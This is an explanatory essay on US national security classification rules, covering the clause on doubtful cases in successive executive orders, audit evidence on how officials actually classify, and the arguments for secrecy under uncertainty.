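# How government secrecy rules treat doubtful cases, whether reform changes the outcome, and what this implies for AI developers

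## How government classification works

Governments classify information by marking it secret on national security grounds and limiting who may see it. In the United States, a person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (informally, given them a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. Presidents, not Congress, have written most of the rules. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first presidential order on classification in March 1940, as Kosar recounts in *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (2009), and later presidents replaced or amended it many times. The most notable exception is information about nuclear weapons, which comes under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 essay from the Knight First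 Amendment Institute, a free-speech center.

Obama set out the present rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). National Security Council staff began work on an overhaul in June 2022, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government. The 2009 order nonetheless remains in force. ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) that it defines the rules, and he mentioned no amendment.

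### The decision to classify

Under section 1.1(a) of the order, an official may classify a piece of information for the first time only if four conditions hold:

- The official is an original classification authority, that is, someone with written power to decide for the first time that a piece of information is classified.
- The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
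- The information belongs to at least one of eight categories. These include weapons systems and military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations.
- The official determines that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and is able to identify or describe that damage.

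The last condition causes most of the difficulty. An official can usually establish the other three by looking something up, but predicting damage means forecasting what other people, often foreign governments, would do with a fact. The order attaches no probability to "reasonably could be expected", and it defines national security broadly, as the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. Because officials must be able to identify or describe the damage, one who feels uneasy about a fact but cannot name any harm that would follow from its release has no authority to classify it. But the official need not write the description down. The document must carry only "a concise reason", and citing the relevant category is enough. Obama's order presumes that releasing information a foreign government supplied in confidence would cause the damage.

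The official also chooses one of three levels, based on how severe the damage from disclosure would be. Confidential is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order defines many terms but not "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so the official must again use judgment to choose between levels. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, the order requires the official to leave it unclassified.

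Finally, the official sets a date or event at which the secrecy ends. If the official can't identify an earlier one, the secrecy lasts ten years, which the official may extend to as much as 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Agencies chose ten years or less in 70 percent of their original decisions in fiscal 2011, according to *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), a reprint of ISOO's announcement on the library-news site infoDOCKET.

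### Original and derivative classification

Everything so far concerns original classification, the first decision that a fact is secret. Few people have the authority to make that decision: ISOO counted 2,362 in fiscal 2011, then the lowest number on record. Some of them hardly use it. At one agency that ISOO inspected in fiscal 2024, four officials held the authority, and none had made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

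After information has been classified, anyone who paraphrases, restates or summarizes it in a new document must mark that document to match the source. This is called derivative classification. It requires no special authority, and a security clearance is generally enough. Derivative classifiers do not assess whether disclosure would do damage. Under Obama's order, they must "observe and respect original classification decisions" and carry the markings forward. Photocopying a classified document is not derivative classification, because it creates no new material.

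Nearly all classification decisions are derivative, which means that the employee marking something secret is applying a decision somebody else has already made. For fiscal 2015, ISOO reported 53,425 original decisions and 52,778,354 derivative ones, according to a release reprinted in infoDOCKET's *Access to Information*. That is about 988 derivative decisions for every original one. Derivative decisions had fallen by 32 percent from the year before while original decisions rose by 14 percent, which may reflect how agencies counted as much as what they classified. ISOO later stopped publishing government-wide counts because the agencies' data were so poor and inconsistent, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. The last counts, for fiscal 2017, were 58,501 original and 49 million derivative decisions. Still, errors in the counting would have to be enormous to change the basic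 proportion.

### One fact, from first decision to e-mail reply

An invented example shows how the parts fit together and where doubt arises. Suppose that in 2026 the Air Force tests a new coastal radar and finds that it can detect a fighter aircraft at 400 kilometers.

The engineer who writes down that number has no original classification authority. If she believes the figure needs classification, she must protect it as if it were already classified and send it to the agency responsible, which then has 30 days to decide. So she has to judge whether to send the number at all before any authorized official has seen it.

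The official can quickly confirm that the first three conditions are met. He has the authority to classify, the government owns the radar, and its range is a capability of a military system. He can also describe how disclosure could cause damage, because an enemy air force that knew the range could plan flights to stay outside it until the last moment. But foreign engineers may already have estimated the range from photographs of the antenna and a guess at the transmitter's power. If so, publication would tell them little, but he cannot find out what they have worked out. He is also unsure whether disclosure would cause serious damage or only damage, and how many years will pass before the radar is obsolete. He settles on classifying the range as Secret for ten years, until 2036.

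His decision then goes into a classification guide, a set of written instructions issued by an original classification authority that lists which facts about a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. The entry for the radar might read "maximum detection range, Secret, declassify in 2036." A senior official must approve each guide personally and in writing. In the week after Obama signed the order, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, said more than two thousand guides were in use and described them as the detailed operating instructions of the whole system.

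Once that entry exists, nobody else has to think about enemy flight plans, but they still have to decide what the entry covers. It plainly covers "400 kilometers", but it is unclear whether it covers "several hundred kilometers", the range against a large bomber, or the statement that the new radar sees farther than the old one. Readers have to decide such cases themselves unless the guide is written carefully enough to settle them in advance. Of the nine guides that ISOO examined in fiscal 2024, three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left much of the decision to the person using the guide. One inspected agency had a compliant guide, but none of the employees whom the inspectors interviewed knew that it existed.

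Next, a staff officer prepares a briefing. On one slide, he writes that the radar will give the coast half an hour's warning of an approaching fighter. He doesn't state the radar's range, which is secret, but anyone who knows that the fighter cruises at 800 kilometers an hour can work out that the range is 400 kilometers. Since derivative classification includes restating a classified fact in new words, the officer probably ought to mark the slide Secret, though he may not notice the problem. Another slide lists the antenna's dimensions, the transmitter's power and the operating frequency. None of these is secret, but an engineer could use them to estimate the range. Obama's order allows officials to classify such a compilation when the items together reveal something that meets the standard for secrecy and that none of them reveals alone, but the guide is unlikely to list every combination.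 Kosar calls this basis for classification the "mosaic theory" and lists it among the more controversial parts of the system, since officials classify information out of fear of what a reader might piece together.

Combining sources can also lengthen the term of secrecy. A derivative classifier who uses several sources must mark the new document with the latest expiry date among them. If the officer's other source is classified until 2051, the briefing will be too, and a colleague who later copies the radar's range from the briefing rather than the guide will probably copy 2051 as well. The range will then stay secret 15 years longer, even though no original classification authority decided that it should.

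The officer e-mails the briefing to a colleague with a short covering note. His e-mail program may include a classification marking tool, which supplies ready-made markings for each level and source, but he still has to choose the right one. Under the order, writers are supposed to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate more freely. He could do that here, but it takes longer than attaching the slides and marking the whole message Secret.

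The colleague replies, "Thanks, does Thursday suit you?" Her e-mail contains classified information and needs the marking if the earlier message, with its half hour of warning, is still below her reply. If she has deleted that message, the marking should come off. Few people check this before sending, and such messages can make up much of an agency's count of classified documents. One agency told ISOO that it had created hundreds of classified documents, and the inspectors found that most were e-mail replies or forwards.

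Only one person in this chain had to decide whether releasing the range would do harm. The engineer had to guess whether somebody else would think so, and the staff officer and his colleague had to decide whether their own words repeated a protected fact. Even if the officer thinks the original decision was a mistake, he has to mark his slides to match it. He can, however, file a formal objection called a classification challenge, as people with access are "encouraged and expected" to do under the order. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution and give them an impartial review.

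### Ways out of secrecy

Most classified information has an expiry date from the start, and the radar's range would stop being secret in 2036 without anyone having to act. A general limit, called automatic declassification, also applies. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification on December 31 of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless the agency has obtained an exemption on one of nine grounds, such as the exposure of a human source. Agencies must keep reviewing the exempt records in a program called systematic declassification review.

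The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that any US person can ask the agency that classified a document to review it, rather than wait for it to be declassified. In this process, called mandatory declassification review, the agency must declassify whatever no longer meets the standard for classification. The request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, and the agency may decline if it has reviewed the same information within the past two years. Agencies were still conducting all these kinds of review under Obama's order in July 2026, when ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) announced new guidance on which historical records reviewers should refer to the State Department.

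If an agency refuses a request, the requester can appeal, first within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995. Its members are senior officials representing the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA may send a voting member when its own information is at issue. The panel also hears appeals from employees who have challenged a classification and rules on agencies' requests for exemptions from automatic declassification. Only the president can overturn its decisions. In August 2026, ISOO reported that more than 1,200 appeals were still waiting for a decision.

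### Who oversees the system

ISOO was set up in 1978 under President Carter and is part of the National Archives. It writes the binding directives that turn the president's order into procedure, approves agencies' own regulations, inspects agencies and reports to the president every year. It also provides ISCAP's staff and oversees Controlled Unclassified Information, which is unclassified government information with limits on its handling or distribution. The director can require an agency to declassify anything he finds it has classified in violation of the order, subject to an appeal to the president. This power is considerable, but the office's reach is limited. In fiscal 2024 it carried out five on-site inspections and read 161 classified documents, while derivative classification decisions numbered in the tens of millions when last counted.

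Agencies do much of the checking themselves. Each must appoint a senior official to run its classification program and regularly review samples of its own decisions. Inspectors general, the independent auditors and investigators inside federal departments, also check classification decisions. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required the inspector general of every department with original classification authority to complete at least two evaluations by the end of September 2016. The evaluations had to examine whether officials were following the rules and which practices might be causing persistent misclassification. An inspector general can interview classifiers, compare their documents with the guides and recommend changes, but cannot declassify anything.

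## What officials are told to do when in doubt, and what they do

The official who classified the radar's range could not find out how much foreign engineers already knew, so he did not know whether publishing the figure would do harm. Under Obama's order, he should have left it unclassified if his doubt was significant. The rules in force in 1983 would have favored secrecy, and those in force in 2005 contained no instruction about doubt.

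The written default is what the governing text tells officials to do when in doubt. The working default is what they actually do, or what their marking software does if they leave its settings alone. A president can change the written default with a signature, but the working default depends on the habits of everyone who marks documents. A default-to-restriction rule, which keeps information secret when it is uncertain whether it needs to be, can therefore survive in practice after a president has removed it from the text.

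### The written default since 1978

In *Executive Order 12065*, Carter (1978) told officials to leave information unclassified if they had "reasonable doubt" about whether to classify it, and to use the less restrictive level if they were unsure which to choose. His reason, given in his *Statement on Issuing Executive Order 12065 Concerning National Security Information* (1978), was that the government "classifies too much information, classifies it too highly and for too long". He made an exception for information from foreign governments and the identities of confidential foreign sources. Officials had to presume that disclosing these would do damage, so they stayed secret in doubtful cases.

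Ronald Reagan reversed the instruction in April 1982 with Executive Order 12356 (misnumbered in one online copy as *Executive Order 12352 re Classifications of National Security Information*, 1982). Officials with reasonable doubt about whether to classify something now had to safeguard it "as if it were classified" until an original classification authority decided, which had to happen within 30 days. If the doubt was about the level of classification, the higher level applied. Relyea (2005), in an earlier edition of *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, describes this as directing classifiers to err on the side of classification. Strictly, the wording covered only the 30 days and didn't tell an authority who was still unsure after that what to do. But Reagan also required officials to classify whatever met the criteria, where Carter had only allowed them to, so an undecided official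 had little reason to choose openness.

Bill Clinton reversed the rule again in April 1995. Under his *Executive Order 12958* (Federal Register, 1995), if there was "significant doubt about the need to classify information, it shall not be classified", and officials with significant doubt about the level were to choose the lower one. Bush's *Executive Order 13292* (2003) deleted both clauses without replacing them and restored the presumption that disclosing foreign government information causes damage. According to Relyea, the review behind these changes began in the summer of 2001, before the September attacks.

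Deleting the clauses removed only the instruction about what to do if an official could not decide. It did not tell anyone to classify when in doubt, and an original classification authority still had to expect damage and be able to describe it. *If in Doubt, Classify* (Aftergood, 2008) describes a case from those years in which one office gave different answers to nearly the same question. In October 2007, the Director of National Intelligence declassified the size of that year's national intelligence budget. The following year, his office refused a request for the 2006 figure, saying it was properly classified.

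Obama restored Clinton's two clauses word for word in December 2009, and kept Bush's presumption about foreign government information.

### What the clause leaves open

Neither Clinton nor Obama explained what makes doubt "significant". Carter's word was "reasonable", and on an ordinary reading a doubt can be reasonable without being significant, so the present clause probably covers fewer cases than Carter's did. If the radar official thinks there is one chance in five that publication would do no harm, most people would call that doubt reasonable, but two officials could disagree in good faith about whether it is significant. The standard they are applying, damage to national security, also has no precise, objective definition, as Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' work on secrecy, points out. He concludes that disputes over classification are inevitable.

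The clause is also hard to enforce. Clinton and Obama both added that the clause does not change the criteria for classification or create "any substantive or procedural rights subject to judicial review". Someone who sues for a document can argue that it fails to meet the criteria, but cannot win by proving that the official who classified it had serious doubts. Enforcement is left to the executive branch, through ISOO, the appeals panel and colleagues who file challenges, but officials rarely record their doubts where any of them could find them.

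The clause is also limited because Obama put it among the standards for original classification and included no counterpart in his rules for derivative classifiers. These classifiers are told to respect earlier decisions and to take training that emphasizes avoiding over-classification, but not what to do when they are unsure whether an earlier decision covers a sentence they have just written. This kind of doubt is far more common. At the Justice Department in 2013, 64 officials could classify information originally, while about 58,000 employees could do so derivatively.

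Employees who think something may need original classification must keep it secret at first. The rule that made the radar engineer protect her figure for up to 30 days while the agency decided appears in Carter's, Clinton's, Bush's and Obama's orders. It applies to employees who believe that information requires classification, whereas Reagan's clause applied to those who merely doubted. But an anxious employee may not distinguish carefully between belief and doubt, and protecting information for a month carries no obvious risk for them.

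### Two laws that settle doubt by their structure

Nuclear information comes under a different system. Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, with a revised definition, in the Act of 1954. It covers data about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. These data are "born secret", meaning they are secret from the moment they exist, without any official having to predict damage, choose a category or sign anything. They remain secret until the government decides that publishing them would pose no undue risk, so they stay secret while officials are undecided.

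Releasing information therefore takes deliberate work. In 1995, the Department of Energy assigned 50 technical and policy experts to a year-long review of thousands of topics in its classification guides. They recommended declassifying hundreds of categories of information, as Aftergood recounts, and the department largely agreed, approving the release of the production history of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, among other things. Officials could presumably have released some of this earlier, but nothing in the structure of the Act required them to consider doing so.

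Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anybody may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify withholding the records, so it is supposed to lose in doubtful cases. However, the first exemption covers information that officials have properly classified under a president's order. Once a document is classified, the dispute is about whether the classification was proper, not whether the public should have the document, and judges usually give considerable weight to the agency's view on that question. Obama's order even allows an agency to classify a document after somebody has requested it, if the information meets the usual standard and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official takes part in or directs the decision for each document.

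On paper, the president's system resembles the Freedom of Information Act more than the Atomic Energy Act, because a new fact remains unclassified until an authorized official acts. This was true even between 2003 and 2009, when the order had no clause on doubt. But for a derivative classifier the default is nearly reversed, because the subject is already secret and the previous document is already marked, so leaving the marking off the next one seems to need a reason.

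### What Justice Department officials do when in doubt

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of and Compliance with Certain Classification Requirements* (2013) provides the most direct evidence of what officials do by default when in doubt. The auditors conducted more than 100 interviews with the department's security staff and officials at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Marshals Service, the Criminal Division and the National Security Division. The audit came out more than three years after Obama restored the clause on doubt.

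Many of the people interviewed told the auditors that they tended to classify information when in doubt. Officials in several parts of the department said they did this to avoid releasing a secret by accident. They did not seem very concerned about classifying too much. Some believed that over-classifying had no consequences, while releasing classified material could have serious ones. The inspector general thought over-classifying did have consequences, and Obama's order does provide for sanctions against people who fail to classify properly. That does not settle whether those officials were right to think that nobody would use the sanctions.

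The auditors didn't publish how many interviewees gave this answer, so we can't calculate a percentage. The finding also covers only one department, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. But the interviewees were in effect admitting that they would ignore the written default, and people seldom invent such admissions for an auditor. Officials in several parts of the department probably classified information when in doubt. It is less certain how far this holds for the Defense Department or the CIA, though it would be surprising if officials there were more willing to disclose information than prosecutors and drug investigators.

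The auditors saw the same leaning in how officials chose expiry dates. At the FBI, the National Security Division and the Criminal Division, classifiers generally set the date 25 years after creation, the longest ordinary term, without looking at a guide. Many who had used several sources made an educated guess. Some entries in the department's guides do prescribe 25 years, but officials also chose it when they did not know how long a secret should last.

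A disagreement over DEA reports showed how the department's reviewers handled a doubtful case. The DEA took unclassified information from its investigative files, removed operational details and anything that could identify its sources and methods, and marked the resulting reports Secret when it sent them to intelligence agencies. The same fact could be unclassified in one file and Secret in another. DEA officials defended this with the mosaic theory, arguing that the reports together could reveal the extent of their operations in a region. The inspector general suspected over-classification and took the question to the department's security staff and its review committee on classification. Both upheld the marking, although the security staff and the DEA conceded that some portions of the reports should not have been marked Secret. Three years later, the inspector general was still worried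 about the practice.

Most of the department's secrets may still have been proper. The same auditors read 141 classified documents and found several that contained wrongly classified information, but no sign of widespread misclassification. The sample was small, and the auditors had picked it by judgment, not at random. The working default also affects only the cases officials are unsure about, so they could classify whenever they are in doubt and still be right most of the time, if such cases are rare or if most of the information in them does need protection.

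### Whether changing the text changed the count

Presidents changed the written default toward secrecy in 1982 and toward openness in 1995, removed it in 2003, and changed it toward openness again in 2009. These changes look like a natural experiment, in which events vary one factor much as a researcher would. If officials follow the text, they should have made more original decisions to classify after 1982, fewer after 1995, perhaps more again after 2003, and fewer after 2009. This prediction seems possible to check, because ISOO has collected yearly counts of these decisions from the agencies.

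However, each change to the rule coincided with other changes that could have affected the count. Clinton's order took effect in October 1995, just after the start of fiscal 1996, so there is a clean break between one year's count and the next. But the Cold War had recently ended, and the same order introduced formal challenges, the appeals panel and a ten-year limit on most new secrets. Any of these could have caused a fall in the count. Bush deleted the clauses in March 2003, in the middle of a fiscal year, 18 months after the September 2001 attacks and in the month the United States invaded Iraq. He also added defense against terrorism to the standard for classification, and "infrastructures" and "protection services" to the subjects that officials may classify. Wars and new threats create more information that needs protecting, so the count could have risen after 2003 even if every official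 had kept following Clinton's rule. Obama's order came with compulsory training, and in the following years some agencies cut the number of people who could classify information originally. The Justice Department, for example, went from 102 to 64 in a single year.

A more basic problem is that agencies count decisions to classify but not decisions to leave something unclassified. Measuring the effect of a rule about doubt would require knowing how many doubtful cases officials faced and what share of them they classified. The count might rise because officials had become more cautious, or because they were handling more secrets. ISOO's published figures show it rising by about a quarter in three years under an unchanged clause, from about 47,000 original decisions in fiscal 2014 to 53,425 in 2015 and 58,501 in 2017.

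Some decisions that agencies report as original are not. Justice Department auditors examined 25 supposedly original decisions and found that in every case somebody had already classified the information in a guide or another document. The National Security Division, which prepares applications for foreign intelligence surveillance warrants, had labeled all 25 original out of long custom. After the 2013 audit, it agreed to stop. The following table uses figures from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit* (2016).

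| National Security Division, fiscal year | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions reported | 3,232 | 3,494 | 3,010 | 0 |
| Derivative decisions reported | 280 | 1,722 | 3,852 | 5,784 |
| Total | 3,512 | 5,216 | 6,862 | 5,784 |

The division's reported total was 65 percent higher in 2015 than in 2012, though part of that rise may reflect better counting. Looking only at the first row would give the impression that the division had stopped creating secrets. Across the whole department, original decisions fell from 4,689 to zero over the same period. The inspector general took the drop as a sign that officials had finally understood the difference between the two kinds of decision, and nobody attributed it to a change in how they dealt with doubt.

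Derivative decisions make up nearly all classification, but their counts are not clearly a better measure, because electronic messages and a few large agencies dominate them. The Energy Department reported 5,737 derivative decisions to ISOO, and about 90 percent of them related to e-mail. The FBI accounted for 99 percent of the Justice Department's total in fiscal 2012. The FBI's count dropped by about 1.25 million between 2014 and 2015, and its own security officials could not identify a specific reason.

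Inspectors general have also found faults in the statistics that agencies send to ISOO. CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general, compared evaluations of 13 departments and agencies from 2013 and 2016. In 2013, ten of the 13 inspectors general found faults in their agencies' statistics, and the other three did not examine them. In 2016, seven found faults, two were satisfied and four did not address the question. Among those who examined the statistics, the share who found faults fell from ten of ten to seven of nine, which is a smaller improvement than the drop from ten to seven suggests.

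Some of the reporting errors were as large as any effect one might hope to detect. The Treasury reported 12,733 derivative decisions for fiscal 2011, but its inspector general added up the figures from the department's own offices and got 6,123. In a later year, the Treasury told ISOO that it had made no original decisions, although one of its offices had reported 14. The Agriculture Department reported 1,464 derivative decisions for fiscal 2015 and had records to support 744. Different parts of the Defense Department made different assumptions about what to count and how to estimate it, and the inspector general judged the totals for both original and derivative decisions unreliable. Improvements in counting can also make figures from different years hard to compare, as when Homeland Security began tracking decisions for three months of the year instead of twelve to get people to count more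 carefully.

The counts for earlier years are no better. A Defense Department commission under the retired general Richard Stilwell reported in 1985 that there were "no verifiable figures" for how much classified material the department and its contractors produced each year. That was three years after Reagan's order, so nobody could reliably have measured the order's effect on the military. ISOO dates from Carter's order, so it has no counts from before 1978.

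The counts therefore cannot establish whether the clause on doubt changed what officials did. Statements from people inside the system are a little more informative. Stilwell's commission concluded that "too much information appears to be classified" at a time when the text favored secrecy. In 2004, when no clause on doubt was in force, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that much the same might well be true. Justice Department officials were still resolving doubt in favor of secrecy in 2013, when the text called for the reverse. Over-classification may have been somewhat worse under Reagan's wording than under Obama's, but changing the order's wording has plainly not been enough to end it.

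## The argument for secrecy under doubt

Officials who classify when in doubt go against the president's instruction, but they have an argument for doing so. A secret they wrongly release cannot be taken back and may get people killed, while one they wrongly keep can be released later. A fact that looks harmless may also reveal a secret to a reader who combines it with other facts. If these points are right, officials have reason to keep a fact secret even when it is probably harmless.

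A federal judge set out much of this argument in 1979. The American political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop it. The experts disagreed about the danger. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the article, while the defendants argued that any diligent reader could find them there. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) concluded from the affidavits that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions". He still barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages, and he knew of no earlier American order like it.

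### Mistakes that cannot be corrected

Warren decided the case by comparing the consequences of a mistaken ruling for either side. Wrongly silencing the magazine would violate the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". It can justify secrecy even if harm is unlikely. Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he feared that it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get the bomb sooner.

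Warren answered the objection that other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway by saying that time itself can be very important. Some classification officers apply this reasoning to all secrecy. Quist (1993), an officer in the Energy Department's nuclear program, examines when secrecy is worthwhile in the handbook *Security Classification of Information*. Quist says classification cannot absolutely prevent an adversary from getting information, but it delays disclosure and so "buys time".

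This makes the first premise weaker than it sounds. Nobody can undo a release, but the country loses only the time for which the secret would otherwise have held. In the hydrogen bomb case, that was a matter of months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, other publications printed the information and the government gave up. Morland's article appeared unaltered that November. The Progressive claimed that trying to suppress the article had disclosed far more technical information than the article contained. Its editors were not neutral, but a lawsuit does show readers which article the government considers dangerous.

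Critics of over-classification accept that wrongly releasing a document can kill people, and Goitein and Shapiro (2011) say so plainly in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Aftergood (2013), in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, names the identities of intelligence sources, current military operations and the design of advanced weapons as clear cases for secrecy. In many other cases, he argues, the security justification is "uncertain or probabilistic". Warren's reasoning applies to those cases only if releasing the document could plausibly lead to disaster. Goitein and Shapiro found a diplomat's account of a wedding in Dagestan marked Confidential, though there is no obvious way its release could do so.

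Secrecy can also lead to deaths. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had not told the FBI about two future hijackers, one who had entered the country and one who held an American visa. The commission blamed a system in which people must show a "need to know" before others share information with them. In a passage that Goitein and Shapiro quote, it wrote that such a system rests on the assumption that "the risk of inadvertent disclosure outweighs the benefits of wider sharing". This is the same disparity of risk, applied inside the government, and the commission considered it out of date.

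The finding does not prove that less classification would have stopped the attacks, because FBI agents can hold clearances and the CIA could have told them about the hijackers without declassifying anything. Classification does more direct damage when the person who needs the information has no clearance. Washington's police chief told Congress that federal agencies sometimes kept intelligence from local police by over-classifying it.

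Needless secrets may also endanger the real ones. The CIA's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal study, found that a "play-it-safe" mentality contributed strongly to over-classification and that "bad secrets devalue good ones". When officials no longer trusted the ordinary markings, they added special controls to protect what they considered truly secret. The agency's central computer system recognized about 1,400 combinations of these controls, and some analysts could not get information they needed. Most of the damage came from these extra controls, since the study found that ordinary over-classification only slightly slowed the flow of information inside the agency, except at the Top Secret level.

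Hathaway (2021), a law professor who held a Top Secret clearance while working at the Defense Department, goes further in *Secrecy's End*, arguing that the supposed trade-off between security and democracy is "mostly illusory" because mass over-classification harms both. She is probably right about the system as a whole. But an official deciding about a single document may still face a real trade-off, because keeping it secret could prevent a death and would add very little to the general disrespect for classification markings.

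### Whether later release makes up for secrecy

A government that keeps a document secret can still release it later, but it cannot undo a release. This is a good reason to wait if officials will soon know more and someone will then review the document again.

Classified records often go years without review. Thomas Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, a private group that requests government records, gave an example in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023). He had asked for the records of a meeting where outside experts without security clearances prepared President George W. Bush for his first talks with Vladimir Putin. The archivists found 1,600 classified pages, already about 20 years old, and told him it would take 12 years just to get them into the queue for review. The committee's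 chairman put the whole backlog at hundreds of millions of pages.

Wrongly keeping a document secret also leaves little evidence of the mistake. Investigators can sometimes trace harm back to a release, but when a harmless document is withheld, the people who would have used it do not know what they missed, so nobody complains and the official does not learn of the mistake.

Even when the government releases information, it may do so too late for the information to be useful. The Defense Department used to publish how many troops it had in each country, but in 2017 it classified the counts for some overseas deployments. A lawsuit eventually forced their release. Hathaway reports that the counts showed no reduction in Iraq until the very end of Donald Trump's first term, and no full withdrawal from Syria, despite his promises. They came out in March 2021, four months after the election in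 which voters could have used them.

The Justice Department's secret legal opinions on torture are a more serious case. Few people were allowed to read them, so other government lawyers could not test the reasoning. The office that issued them later got a new head, who found the reasoning flawed and withdrew them, but they had already been in force for months. Goitein and Shapiro think the department might never have issued them if more of its own lawyers had seen them first. After the opinions were released, the public could debate what the government had done, but it had no chance to debate the decision beforehand.

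So the third premise holds for information that keeps its value, such as a historical record or a scientific result that nobody urgently needs, but not for information that people need by a certain date.

### The mosaic argument

Defenders of secrecy also argue that information that looks harmless can be dangerous when combined with other information. In *CIA v. Sims*, the Supreme Court said that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can be of great importance to someone with "a broad view of the scene". Emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* notes that federal judges still cite this line. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government claimed that it could suppress even public facts if they became dangerous when "synthesized and collated". Warren gave this argument some weight, pointing out that the physicist G. I. Taylor had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion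 from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

Taylor's feat supports both sides. It shows that a skilled reader can deduce a secret from material that looks harmless. But a country with scientists like Taylor can make such deductions itself, so suppressing an article that spells them out mainly hinders less capable countries.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, says the argument is uncontroversial as a fact about the world. But the government usually offers it as a reason to withhold a particular piece of information, and it is a reason to withhold almost anything. An official never knows which other facts an enemy has, so he cannot prove that releasing one more would not complete the picture. According to *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012), the idea began as a way of analyzing intelligence and then spread to the courts, where the government has used it to keep evidence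 out of lawsuits and to defeat detainees' petitions for release. Charles Davis, who studies freedom of information, told Defense Media Network that a range of agencies increasingly relied on it to refuse requests for records.

Aftergood gives an example of how far this argument can be taken. In 1999, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, swore that disclosing the size of the intelligence budget request would damage national security. He reasoned that anyone who compared the request with the previous year's budget could tell whether the government thought its spies were doing well enough. A federal court accepted this. Yet the government had published the budget total in 1997 and 1998, did so again from 2007, and now publishes the requests too. Tenet's inference was not absurd, but the government evidently no longer considers it a good enough reason for secrecy.

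The mosaic argument is weak as a reason to withhold any one fact, but much stronger as a reason for somebody to consider related facts together. Suppose an enemy needs ten facts to work out a secret, and an official is deciding whether to release one of them. If the enemy has an even chance of getting each of the other nine elsewhere, the chance that he gets them all is 1 in 512, or about 0.2 percent. An official who considers only that one fact could reasonably release it. But if ten officials reason this way about ten different facts, together they release the whole secret.

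That person does not have to withhold all ten. In the radar example, if an enemy cannot measure the transmitter's power, keeping that one number secret may be enough to protect the range, and the Air Force can publish the antenna's dimensions and the operating frequency.

Obama's rule on compilations imposes a limit of this kind, and a NASA regulation, *§ 1203.302*, states it explicitly: the combination must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. An official who follows it has to say what the combination would reveal, and cannot rely on a general worry that a clever reader might find something. The limit still depends on officials applying it honestly, since a court or an inspector will rarely know enough to contradict them.

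### How likely harm has to be

The premises so far do not tell an official how small a risk is worth taking. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a document does harm, *H* the loss if it does, and *C* the loss from keeping a harmless document secret. If he releases the document, the expected loss is *pH*. If he classifies it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the secrecy is needless only if the document was harmless. Classifying is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

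*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a harmful release is 20 times as bad as needless secrecy, say *H* = 100 and *C* = 5, the threshold for classifying is a 5/105, or about 4.8 percent, chance of harm. An official who cares only about the public should then classify a document even if he is 90 percent sure it is harmless. This is the strongest form of the argument for secrecy under doubt, and it doesn't depend on exaggerating the danger.

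The objections above are largely claims about the size of *H* and *C*. If needless secrecy also blocks sharing and comes too late to correct, *C* might be 20, which raises the threshold to about 17 percent. If the secret would also have leaked soon anyway, *H* might be only 50, and with *C* still at 20 the threshold rises to about 29 percent. Warren, by contrast, thought that *H* was enormous. He also thought that *C* was small, because he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. With a large enough *H*, almost any probability of harm justifies secrecy, so it matters whether the feared disaster is realistic.

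Quist reached a similar conclusion using standards of proof from the courts instead of numbers. For the most crucial subjects, he thought officials should classify information unless they were certain beyond a reasonable doubt that releasing it would not help an adversary. For merely important subjects, which he expected to be the majority outside the nuclear field, they should classify only if the risks of release outweighed the benefits, or clearly outweighed them when the information mattered greatly to public debate. If officials were too uncertain to judge the balance, he thought they should keep the status quo, leaving new facts unclassified and nuclear secrets classified.

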